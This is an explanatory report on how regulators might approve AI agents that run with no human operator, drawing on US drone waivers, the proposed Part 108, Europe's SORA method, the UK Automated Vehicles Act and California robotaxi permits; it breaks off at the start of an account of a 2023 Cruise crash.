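# Regulatory approval for autonomous AI agents with no human operator

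## What it means to approve an AI agent that no person operates

Regulatory approval is a public authority's permission for an activity that could harm other people. Regulators already approve some drones, cars and ships that run with no person aboard, and the spread of AI agents raises the question of whether they could approve software similarly. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps towards it and acts on other computer systems.

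A manufacturer might hand its supplier payments to such an agent. Overnight, the agent reads each invoice that has arrived by email, finds the matching purchase order, compares quantities and prices with the delivery record, and tells the bank to pay. If an invoice is slightly above the agreed price, the agent decides whether to pay it, hold it or write to the supplier. Nobody watches it do this, and the finance staff find a list of what it has paid when they arrive at nine.

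Companies automated payments long before AI agents existed, but a conventional payment program follows written rules that an auditor can read in advance. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish "goal autonomy", which stays with the human, from "solution autonomy", which the agent has. For example, a manufacturer decides that valid invoices should be paid on time, and the agent works out how. The agent starts the transaction itself and may call on other software or other agents. An instruction to pay valid invoices therefore determines much less of what will happen than a conventional program's code does.

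The example is realistic. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) is a discussion paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work. It places software that submits expense claims from start to finish in the middle of a five-level scale of autonomy. It also describes a system at the insurer Allianz in which seven agents gather evidence and process a single claim for spoiled food.

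The manufacturer could run the same agent under three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a clerk must approve each payment before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, payments go out without approval, but somebody watches and can intervene. With no human operator, payments go out with nobody there to intervene. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that choosing between such arrangements is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every act, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. A regulator can therefore specify the arrangement as well as the software in an approval.

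In practice the boundaries are not always clear. A clerk who approves four hundred payments an hour is only nominally in the loop, and both Feng and colleagues and Reed and colleagues warn of this kind of rubber-stamping. At the top of the scale that Feng and colleagues propose, a person can only read the agent's activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The overnight payment run has slightly less human oversight than that, because nobody is near the switch until morning.

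### What "operator" can mean

The word "operator" causes confusion in this field because people use it for three roles. It can mean the person at the controls, such as a pilot or the clerk who keys in a payment. It can mean a supervisor who doesn't use the controls but watches, perhaps over several machines at once, and can step in. It can also mean the organisation that answers for the activity, as when "bus operator" refers to the company rather than the driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Reed and colleagues note, provides for certifying both self-driving vehicles and their operators, which are organisations.

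Writers on AI agents also use "operator" in conflicting senses. For Feng and colleagues, the operator is the human who directs the work while the agent helps on request, which is their lowest level of autonomy. On the DRCF scale, the "operator" is the software itself, once it can complete a bounded task. For the purposes of approval, a human operator is a person who directs or watches a system while it runs and can step in. An agent without one can still have an organisation behind it.

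Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, explains that under British law the person inside a self-driving car doesn't count as the driver while the car drives itself, and the carmaker or software developer is responsible for how it drives. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, takes a similar approach to software. Banks remain fully responsible for AI that they buy, and senior managers answer for the models in their area, as Stan reported in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026). Responsibility falls on the maker of the car but on the bank that uses the software, so in both cases a company is still responsible when no person is at the controls. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer would still be responsible for its invoice agent, even without the clerk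 or a night supervisor.

An organisation can be answerable for a failure that it could not have prevented and cannot explain. Reed and colleagues point out that the developer, which builds and trains the model, knows its common failures but not what each customer will do with it. The deployer, which uses the agent in its business (Reed and colleagues call it the "user"), knows the business but may never hear of those failures. They also cite the Mills Review, a 2026 study for the FCA of how AI will affect retail finance, which warned that regulators may struggle to identify who is responsible in practice once firms delegate functions to autonomous AI. In all of these examples, an organisation can still be formally responsible, but it is harder to tell whether it keeps enough control to deserve that role. The answer may well differ between a company that designs its own car and one that rents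 an agent by the month.

### Kinds of permission

Regulators have several ways of saying yes, and each asks something different of the applicant.

| Permission | What it covers | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, or authorisation | An organisation carrying on an activity | That it has the people, money and controls to do so properly |
| Certification | A product or a design | That the product meets a stated standard, usually through tests and documents |
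| Waiver or exemption | A departure from a stated rule, on conditions | Why it needs to depart from the rule, and what it will do instead to keep the risk acceptable |
| Regulatory sandbox | A supervised trial, limited in time and scale | A test plan, protection for the people affected, and readiness to share the results |

British financial regulation relies on licensing. Nobody may carry on a listed financial activity unless they are "authorised or exempt", as Reed and colleagues summarise the statute. An exemption here is a standing exception for a class of people, though elsewhere the word means roughly the same as a waiver. Certification suits things that don't change after they are tested. Reed and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a "high-risk" system can either show that the system meets an agreed standard or submit it to a national authority for testing.

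Feng and colleagues propose a certificate for AI agents on similar lines. A developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it stays at or below a given level of autonomy, and an outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. If the agent gained a new tool or moved to a new setting, the certificate would lapse and the developer would have to reapply. The certificate would cover only how much the agent does without a person, not whether it is safe.

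The FCA already offers a sandbox for firms still experimenting with AI and a separate live-testing scheme for firms ready to roll out new AI applications, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

Waivers fit business software poorly because they apply only where the applicant would otherwise break a rule. Drone companies ask US regulators for waivers because the ordinary flight rules are written for pilots who can see their aircraft. Generally, no similar rule requires a person to approve each payment a company makes to its suppliers. Where a company does require that approval, it is usually an internal control, so a regulator has nothing to waive.

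The term "safety case" recurs in approvals of machines that run without a person. It means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that the argument has to be about outcomes, so a list of tests passed is not enough, and that it starts by assuming the system is unsafe.

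The responsible party is the person or organisation that an approval names as answerable to the regulator. Firms that took part in a DRCF series on agents asked for something similar, a clear "issuer of record", because responsibility is split when one company's agent works inside another company's systems.

Operating limits are the conditions within which an approval holds, such as place, speed, task, data or spending. For the invoice agent, they might be suppliers already on file, one bank account and a nightly cap on payments. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the Mills Review has a similar idea for consumers, who should be able to give an agent authority within defined limits and take it back.

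### Where things stand in December 2026

Neither Britain nor China appears to run a general approval scheme for business software agents, and the EU's AI Act does not amount to one. That finding does not extend to the United States or Singapore.

Britain has come closest in finance. On 24 November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms that build or use agents. Stan reports that the FCA draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. Once an agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the firm behind it must work out which of those activities need authorisation, and calling itself a technology provider does not exempt it. This is ordinary licensing in one sector, and the firm holds the licence. Much of the concern is with agents that act for consumers. Under this approach, a manufacturer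 that pays its own bills with its own software probably needs no licence, but a vendor that moves money for its clients might.

Britain does not seem about to introduce a special regime for agents either. The FCA plans no extra regulations for AI and relies on its existing frameworks. The law firm Freshfields (2026) noted in July that the Mills Review did not recommend AI-specific regulation. The four DRCF regulators took the same approach in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about the DRCF's work on the same subject. Neither the statement nor the letter is about agents in a company's back office.

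China has moved closer to requiring permits, but for devices. *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026), on the *People's Daily* news site 人民网, reported that agents preinstalled on phones will need a permit. A few days earlier, 赵 (2026) reported in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* that the industry ministry would tighten control over network access for devices with built-in agents. Other Chinese measures deal with identity and good conduct. A national standard from June gives agents what Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, calls digital ID cards. These help others identify an agent but don't show whether anyone has judged it safe. In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a self-regulatory convention on agents. None of the eight measures listed in *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline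 Pact* (2026) is a permit.

In the EU, regulation depends on how the system is used. Reed and colleagues read the AI Act as largely excluding systems outside its high-risk and general-purpose categories, and paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses. The developer of the underlying model has its own duties, but these do not amount to approval of how the manufacturer uses the model.

The manufacturer can still switch on its agent without anyone's approval, as long as it follows existing laws on payments, records and personal data. By contrast, a drone company needs a regulator's permission to fly beyond its pilot's sight. An approval scheme for such agents would therefore need either a new legal duty to apply or a reason for companies to apply voluntarily.

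### The question in a form that evidence can answer

It is more useful to ask which features of drones and driverless cars make their approvals work, and whether software agents share those features, than to ask whether agents are "like" these systems, which mostly produces opinions. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation of self-driving vehicles is specific to driving, so it is hard to draw general conclusions from it, whereas an agent is a general-purpose technology that each business adapts to its own ends. This objection is stronger against a wholesale comparison than against one that considers each feature separately.

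The most obvious option is to approve a machine for use within a bounded place, such as flights over one quarry or driving in one city. It is usually clear when the machine has left. For software, regulators would need to establish whether a list of permitted accounts, tools and trading partners confines an agent as firmly as a geographic boundary confines a drone.

Stable design matters because a certificate covers the tested version. An agent's conduct can shift as its interactions accumulate, which Reed and colleagues call "runtime behavioural drift", and a developer may also replace the underlying model. The relevant evidence is whether an agent's behaviour in testing predicts its behaviour some months into use.

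Approvals of machines also depend on failures being visible. A collision leaves damage that people can see and investigators can examine. For an invoice agent, visibility would be measured by the share of wrong payments that someone notices and how long it takes to notice them.

The regulator can also stop the activity by grounding a fleet or suspending a permit. Stan notes that the FCA can already step in when a firm provides regulated services without approval. It is not yet settled which authority would hold that power over an agent that pays invoices for a manufacturer, or whether an order against one deployer would apply to the same agent used by a thousand other companies.

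## What drone waivers permit and who answers under them

In the United States, a company that wants to fly a drone out of its pilot's sight has to ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to waive a rule. The FAA posts these waivers on its website. They show in some detail which risks a regulator will accept from a machine that mostly flies itself, and whom it expects to take responsibility for them.

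Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations has covered drones under 55 pounds since 2016, and the FAA wrote it for a person watching a single aircraft. *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires that someone be able to see the drone throughout the flight, bars anyone from flying two at once, and prohibits most flights over bystanders. The FAA waives some of these rules for pilots who show that they "can still fly safely using alternative methods" (FAA, *Part 107 Waivers*).

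Under section 107.200, in eCFR's *Waiver policy and requirements*, the head of the FAA may issue a waiver on finding that the operation "can safely be conducted" under the waiver's terms. The section sets no numerical threshold for safety. The applicant must supply a complete description of the operation and a justification, and the FAA may add any limits it considers necessary. The holder may depart from the rules only as far as the waiver allows.

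### The Skydio waiver

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), number 107W-2026-00207, waives six rules for Skydio, a Californian company that makes drones and the docking stations they launch from. The waiver took effect on 8 July 2026 and runs until 31 July 2030.

| Section | Ordinary rule | Skydio's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 107.31 | Someone must be able to see the drone throughout the flight | The pilot may fly it out of sight |
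| 107.35 | One drone per person at a time | Up to 20 per remote pilot |
| 107.39 | No flight over people outside the operation, with exceptions | Brief passes only, with a parachute fitted |
| 107.145 | Restrictions on flight over moving vehicles | Brief passes only, with a parachute fitted |
| 107.51(c) | At least 3 miles' visibility | At least 1 mile |
| 107.51(d) | Set distances from cloud | No set distance, but never in cloud |

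The FAA's only stated reason for finding that the flights can be conducted safely is that "you have established adequate mitigations for risks involved with operating your sUA" (small unmanned aircraft). The same sentence appears in the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Carotene, a Florida company whose waiver took effect six days later for rather different flights. This standard wording shows that the FAA was satisfied, but the reasons must be in Skydio's application, which the certificate incorporates and the posted file omits. Several terms depend on that application, including where Skydio may fly and which software must control the fleet, so an outsider can't determine the exact limits.

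The waiver names Jeff Horne as the Responsible Person, who answers to the FAA for the safety of the flights. Before any flight, the Responsible Person must make sure the crew know the waiver's terms and the ordinary drone rules, and must keep written proof. The FAA can also ask to see a current list of pilots with their certificate numbers, a list of drones with their registrations, and the training records. For flights in certain airspace around airports, the Responsible Person must file a notice to other pilots one to three days ahead.

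According to FAA guidance reproduced by MTSU, a university in Tennessee, the responsible party does not need a pilot certificate and may represent an organisation, but should be someone with ongoing knowledge of the flights. The remote pilot in command is in charge of the flight, is legally responsible for it under US rules, and may sit anywhere in the continental United States.

One remote pilot may run up to 20 drones. Nobody can steer that many by hand, so the drones follow routes the crew has programmed in advance. The control station must display each drone's position, height, speed, battery and signal strength, and alert the pilot if a drone leaves its area or loses its link. The pilot is therefore a human on the loop, who monitors the drones and takes over manually when necessary. The published terms set no time limit for responding to an alert and don't cover several alerts at once.

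Much of the protection therefore comes from equipment that doesn't depend on the pilot. A geofence, a boundary set in software, keeps each drone inside the approved area. Each drone also carries an independent flight termination system so it can recover safely inside that area if the control system fails. The crew must check both before every flight, and a failure in one drone must not disturb the others. Each drone may weigh no more than 6 pounds and usually has to stay below 200 feet, or within 100 feet of the top of a nearby object. It may not fly over open-air crowds or hover over anybody who isn't part of the operation.

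The waiver also limits Skydio to the make and model in its application, with the same docking station and parachute, and Skydio may replace a broken part only with an identical one. Anything else needs a new request. The rules for software are looser, because the maintenance terms allow for upgrades. If an upgrade "may appreciably affect the flight characteristics", the drone needs a check flight before it returns to commercial work. The terms don't specify when an upgrade counts as a design change, and in practice Skydio, which builds the drones it flies, will often decide. A company that rents an invoice agent could not easily judge this.

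Skydio must keep a signed and dated log of all maintenance, with the name of whoever did the work, and must record the result of each check flight. The FAA may cancel the waiver at any time. It generally does so when the holder no longer needs the waiver or abuses it, or when unforeseen safety factors develop. Breaching any single provision is enough for the FAA to cancel. If the crew find that they are breaking a term, they must stop flying as soon as they safely can.

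Most of these terms are standard. Carotene's waiver has the same duties for its Responsible Person, the same ban on design changes and the same maintenance log, almost word for word. It is stricter on one point: after any maintenance, the crew must carry out a test flight under the ordinary rules. Only Skydio's waiver permits flying 20 drones, and only Skydio's requires an independent flight termination system. That suggests the FAA wanted the extra equipment in return for allowing less supervision.

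### Whether the FAA can waive the pilot

Under its waiver, Skydio still needs a pilot, though that pilot may be far away and responsible for 20 aircraft. The FAA could not have waived the duty to have a remote pilot in command (section 107.19), because it is not among the rules the agency may waive under Part 107. Section 107.205, in eCFR's *List of regulations subject to waiver* (2016), gives the complete list. Its ten entries cover keeping the drone in sight, visual observers, flying several drones, giving way to other aircraft, flight over people and over moving vehicles, controlled airspace, lights at night, launching from a vehicle, and limits such as speed and height.

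eCFR's *Remote pilot in command* (2016) requires someone to take that role before or during the flight. This person is "directly responsible" for the operation, is its "final authority", and must "have the ability to direct" the drone so that it complies with the rules. An employee named on a form but with no working link to the aircraft would not meet this requirement. The list of waivable rules also leaves out the pilot's certificate, the checks before take-off and the duty to report accidents.

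An exemption is a separate legal route, and the answer there is less clear. Part 107 does not apply to an operation that a company conducts under certain statutory exemptions, unless the exemption provides otherwise, so an exempt flight could in principle fall outside the pilot rule altogether. In its *Grant of Exemption* to Industrial Skyworks, a building inspection company that petitioned in 2014 and 2015, the FAA wrote that it had no power to excuse pilots from the certificate that Congress requires. A later statute lets the Secretary of Transportation decide whether some drone operations need such a certificate, so that limit may no longer apply. Even so, a flight without a certificated pilot is not the same as a flight with no one in command, and the best-known exemption of recent years allowed neither.

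### What American Robotics was allowed to do

In January 2021 the FAA gave that exemption to American Robotics, a Massachusetts company whose Scout drone surveys farms, mines and energy sites from a weatherproof base. Niles, in *Fully Autonomous Drone Operation Approved*, described it as permission for the first "truly autonomous" flight of its kind. The Next Web and Fox Business ran similar headlines, *US regulator approves first-ever fully autonomous commercial drone flights* (2021) and *FAA approves first fully-automated commercial drone flight*.

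American Robotics still needed a remote pilot after its 2021 exemption, contrary to the headlines. Before the exemption, the company had two waivers that let it fly its drone out of sight, but the pilot had to stand beside the drone to check it before take-off. The FAA can't waive those checks, so the company needed an exemption. It also asked for relief from a range of rules for ordinary aircraft, including one on pilot certificates. The FAA's *Partial Grant of Exemption* (2021) refused that relief on the ground that those rules did not apply to a small drone, but it allowed the pilot to do the pre-flight checks from somewhere else.

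The exemption requires American Robotics to assign a remote pilot to each flight. The pilot logs in and confirms that the drone has passed an inspection within the past seven days. Remote checks of the aircraft and its base follow, along with an inspection using the base's cameras and a review of the weather, notices to pilots and the flight path. If any check fails, the flight is delayed. The roof of the base opens only after the pilot approves the mission, and a last round of sensor checks follows before take-off. The pilot has "ultimate responsibility for the entire flight" and may not let it continue after learning that the drone is no longer safe.

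The Scout therefore had a human in the loop at take-off and a human on the loop in the air. Some actions in flight took effect without approval. According to the company, ground sensors listened for other aircraft, and if one threatened to come within two miles, the system ordered the drone to descend at once. In its petition, the company called the Scout "highly automated", which seems fair. Niles reported that each drone in the air needed its own remote pilot, so Skydio's 20-to-one ratio is the bigger change in supervision.

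The permission also covered only research, crew training and market surveys, in daylight, below 400 feet and over rural land with controlled access. The following year, DroneDJ's *American Robotics secures FAA approval for commercial deployment of Scout drone systems* (2022) reported a further exemption that allowed full commercial operations. The FAA's later *Certificate of Waiver* (2024) for the company still names a Responsible Person and refers to a remote pilot in command.

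### The company in place of the pilot

On 7 August 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration published a draft rule, known as Part 108, that would let companies routinely fly drones beyond the pilot's sight without case-by-case waivers. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls the proposal a "corporate responsibility model" because it would shift the main responsibility for safety from individuals to the operating organisation.

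The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two kinds of permission. A company with a small fleet of lighter drones and a limited scope would need a permit, which the FAA could issue promptly. Larger, heavier or faster operations would need a certificate. For these, the FAA would review the plans thoroughly and monitor the company more closely, and the company would need a safety management system, a standing process for finding and reducing risks. The FAA would have to approve the area of flight in both cases.

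Inside the company, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, legal compliance and staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate.

| | Part 107 with a waiver | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers to the FAA | A named Responsible Person, and the remote pilot for each flight | The operating organisation |
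| Who oversees the flight | The remote pilot in command | A flight coordinator |
| Pilot certificate | Required for the remote pilot | Not required |
| Maximum weight | Under 55 pounds | 1,320 pounds, including the load |
| Paid delivery of other people's goods out of sight | Not available by waiver | Allowed |
| Reports to the FAA | Serious injury, or property damage above $500 | Also flight hours, loss of control, unplanned landings and security breaches |

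Summaries differ on whether the proposal would always require a coordinator, which affects how far it removes the person watching the drone. The FAA's fact sheet lists both a supervisor and a coordinator as required positions. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025), companies would appoint coordinators only "as needed". If so, a company might argue that a sufficiently automated flight needs none, although the requirement to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight counts against that reading. In either case, a supervisor within the company would still answer for safety, even if nobody was watching a particular drone.

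*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the proposed move to company responsibility better reflects how businesses run drone programmes. The company, rather than the pilot in charge of one flight, chooses the software, the maintenance schedule and the number of drones per shift, and it can correct a fault across the whole fleet. CSIS traces the proposal to 70 recommendations from a committee whose members included two drone delivery businesses, Amazon Prime Air and Wing.

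Some pilots object that the draft leaves no place for them. DroneXL (2025) set out a proposal to add a category of low-risk flights, in which a certificated remote pilot would fly by hand or along simple programmed routes. It would leave the rest of Part 108 largely intact, so the dispute is mainly about whether small operators must take on the work of a compliance department to fly a mapping mission. A deeper worry is that the FAA can act against a pilot's certificate, but a flight coordinator would have none to lose, so the FAA would have to act against the company instead. CSIS doubts that the FAA has the capacity to police many new entrants and finds little in the draft on maintenance standards.

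The Part 108 rule is not yet law. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, received the final version on 10 July 2026. On 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the office still had it. In January, the FAA had reopened public comments on which aircraft must give way and how aircraft make themselves visible to drones. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. Until a final rule takes effect, companies depend on waivers and exemptions.

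### How Europe scores the risk

CSIS criticizes draft Part 108 partly for confusing the risk to people on the ground with the risk of hitting other aircraft. The draft would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but only in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. CSIS argues that population density, though a good guide to how many people a falling drone might hit, is a poor guide to whether the drone will meet a helicopter. Europe's usual method scores the two risks separately.

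The method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. European operators use it for flights that are too risky for the basic rules but don't need the full certification required for an airliner. The operator works through the steps and submits the result to the national authority, which decides whether to authorise the flights. The main steps in version 2.5, which JARUS published in 2024, are as follows.

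1. The operator describes the flight: the aircraft, the place, the crew and the procedures.
2. It finds the ground risk class in a table that sets the drone's size and speed against the number of people living below. Measures such as a parachute can lower the class, if the operator can show that they work.
3. It finds the air risk class, from a (almost no other aircraft) to d (many), according to the type of airspace. Flying only at quiet times or in a smaller area can lower it. What remains determines how well the drone or its crew must detect and avoid other traffic.
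4. A second table combines the two classes into an assurance level from I to VI.
5. The level determines which safety objectives the operator must meet, and how strong the proof must be. They cover matters such as crew training, maintenance, procedures and the design of the drone. The operator must also show that the drone will stay out of neighbouring areas.

Suppose a company wants to inspect a power line with a drone that the pilot will not be able to see during the flight. The drone is 90 centimetres across and has a top speed of 20 metres per second, and the line crosses countryside with about 300 people per square kilometre. A drone of that size and speed, flown over fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, starts in ground risk class 4. The company fits a parachute and has test results showing that it greatly reduces the harm from a fall, so the ground risk class drops to 3. The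 flight stays below 500 feet in uncontrolled rural airspace, so it is in air risk class b. Ground class 3 with air class b gives assurance level II.

Without the parachute, the ground class would stay at 4 and the level would rise to III. If part of the line ran through controlled airspace, though not close to an airport, the air class would become c. The level would then be IV with or without the parachute, because the greater danger would be in the air. At level II, the company can meet many of the objectives by declaring that it meets them. At level IV, it needs supporting evidence for most of them and an outside check on some.

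Anyone with the same facts can repeat this calculation and see which fact changed the answer, which the FAA's one-sentence finding doesn't allow. But the scores are ranks, not measured accident rates, and they depend heavily on inputs that the authority has to judge, such as whether the parachute tests were good enough. The two risks also aren't fully separate, since low-level flight over a town starts in a higher air class than the same flight over fields.

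European law also goes further than the US rules on the role of the pilot. The EU's 2019 drone regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. For ordinary flights in this middle category, the operator must designate a remote pilot, but for an autonomous operation it may instead ensure that the pilot's tasks are properly allocated throughout the flight. The law can therefore allow a drone with no human operator, provided that an organisation holds the authorisation and can show who or what performs each task. This is difficult under SORA because several of its objectives are written for a trained remote crew.

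### From terms on paper to conduct in the air

A waiver is reliable evidence of what the FAA permitted and on what terms, but not of whether the holder complied. Most of that evidence stays with the holder. Skydio provides its training records, pilot lists and maintenance logs to the FAA on request, but its waiver does not require regular figures on flights, alerts or occasions when a drone left its area. Under the ordinary rules, the remote pilot must report a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or damage above $500 to someone else's property within ten days. The pilot would not normally have to report a drone that strayed over a road and came back without hitting anything.

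The American Robotics case shows the same imbalance between evidence before and after approval. The FAA had a risk assessment, manuals, results of tests against low-flying aircraft in Nevada, and figures on flights, hours and incidents from 2018 and 2019. It relied partly on material the company had marked as proprietary, which the FAA listed but did not release in full. It granted the exemption partly because the flights would provide "critical data" on remote operations. Yet none of the exemption's 14 conditions requires the company to report results, although the accompanying waiver may.

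American Robotics got broader terms in 2022, and Carotene's waiver replaced one from 2024, but neither change proves that the earlier flights went well. A clean record can mean safe flying or hardly any flying, and the certificates don't list flight hours. Comparing accident rates with and without waivers would require hours and incidents for both groups. Part 108 would require operators to report total flight hours for each drone, which would supply some of the missing data.

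## How driverless cars and crewless ships are approved, and their record since

By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered more than 270 million miles in the United States with nobody at the wheel. No drone company has a public record of that size under its waivers. Britain has almost no driverless mileage but a more complete law, the Automated Vehicles Act, which divides up a driver's duties when there is no driver. California's experience shows what can happen after a regulator approves driverless cars.

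### Britain's design for a car with no driver

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A remote pilot with 20 drones does this kind of monitoring. A car that needs such a person would fail the Act's self-driving test.

To pass the test, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally in specified places and conditions. The transport secretary judges safety against a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer with them than without. Neither aim is defined by a number. The first borrows from existing driving law, in which courts decide whether somebody drove carelessly by asking what a competent and careful driver would have done.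 This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

An authorisation can cover one car or a whole type. It must identify each self-driving feature, where and when the car may use it, and whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who can take over. That person isn't liable for how the car drives itself, but still counts as the driver for other purposes, so must be licensed and sober. If the car signals the person to take over, the immunity ends when the allowed time runs out.

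Where there is no user in charge, the car may be empty, and the duties pass to organisations.

| Role | What it answers for | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Keeping the car able to pass the self-driving test | An order to fix the fault or compensate people, a financial penalty, or loss of the authorisation |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | Detecting and responding to problems during a journey | Similar orders and penalties, or loss of the licence |
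| Nominated individual, if regulations require one | The safety information the organisation gives the government | Criminal conviction, alongside the organisation |

The self-driving entity and the operator must both be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and one company may fill both roles. The self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives. In the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, the government expects operators to monitor their cars' status and journeys, and perhaps to send out support vehicles or help the software remotely. A remote assistant might identify an object or suggest a path, but the help should not be safety-critical, and the driving software makes the final decision. The department also asked how many cars one assistant should support.

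If a driverless car does something that would be an offence with a person in control, the Act treats it as a traffic infraction, with no need to prove a state of mind. The government can then act against the self-driving entity, unless the operator's failure was the sole cause. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement after a single infraction. They can also suspend it temporarily on suspicion while they investigate. The Department for Transport intends to start with advice and warnings for lesser problems.

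The Act also requires the transport secretary to monitor how authorised cars perform and publish the conclusions every year. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame, as inspectors already do for aircraft. The British design is well ahead of Skydio's waiver on monitoring and investigation.

### Who answers for the safety information

This system depends on what companies tell the government. A self-driving entity or operator, or an applicant to become one, commits an offence if it gives false or misleading safety information or withholds information it has a duty to provide. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

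The Act allows regulations to require a company to nominate an individual to answer for this information, provided the individual consents, but does not itself require it. The Department for Transport has since written that it expects companies to nominate "a senior person responsible" for full and accurate safety information, so a requirement is likely but not yet settled.

If the company commits the offence, a nominated person would also be guilty unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. The nominee can be guilty even if the company avoids liability by proving its own diligence. Senior managers who consent to the offence or connive in it are also liable, whether or not they were nominated.

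Under the American drone rules, the remote pilot in command is responsible for the flight, whereas the British nominee would be responsible for whether the company has told the truth about its cars. The nominee would therefore need access to the company's records and enough authority to correct them. An AI agent that handles invoices could have a similar nominee without anyone watching its payments.

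### What Britain has put into force

Most of the Act is not yet in force. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, expects it to take full effect from late 2027. Ministers cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved the Statement of Safety Principles, which was still a draft in September 2026. That month, ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft on behalf of transport technology firms. The division of duties between entity and operator therefore has no operating record.

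The government brought one part forward for pilot schemes, and since 15 May 2026 companies have been able to apply for a permit to carry passengers with no driver aboard. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that permits can last up to five years but that the first will run for about 12 to 18 months. For a taxi-like service, the local taxi licensing authority must also consent, according to the official guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026).

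*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that by early September nobody in London had completed even the first stage of the application. Uber and the British company Wayve launched a service there on 3 September by an older route, with their cars licensed by Transport for London as private hire vehicles. A driver must therefore sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible throughout the journey. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that the approval covers up to 15 cars for a one-year trial. The cars still had drivers at the start of November, according to *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (EconoTimes, 2026).

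In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), members of the London Assembly Transport Committee noted that companies base their safety claims on studies in American cities, and were not convinced that the results would carry over to London's more complex roads. Witnesses had told them of hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres and awkward encounters with emergency services. The committee wants Transport for London, which can currently only give or refuse consent, to take over the power to grant permits from the government. Its doubt about the evidence seems reasonable, but only driving in London can settle it, and a short permit for a small fleet is one way to allow that.

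### California's permits

California divides the approval of driverless cars between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. To test without a driver, a company must certify, among other things, that a communication link lets a remote operator follow the car's location and status and talk to anyone inside. The DMV issues its permits to the manufacturer, which in practice is the company that builds the driving system.

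For years California's police had no workable way to ticket a car with nobody in it. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could only notify the company. Since 1 July 2026, a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has partly filled this gap by letting officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, and its effect depends on whether the DMV then acts on the permit. The British government, by contrast, will be able to impose a penalty for the infraction itself.

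The DMV's main power is over the permit, which it can restrict without revoking. In August 2023 it asked Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. Two months later it suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether, as much because of a meeting as because of a crash.

### What Cruise told the regulator

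On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

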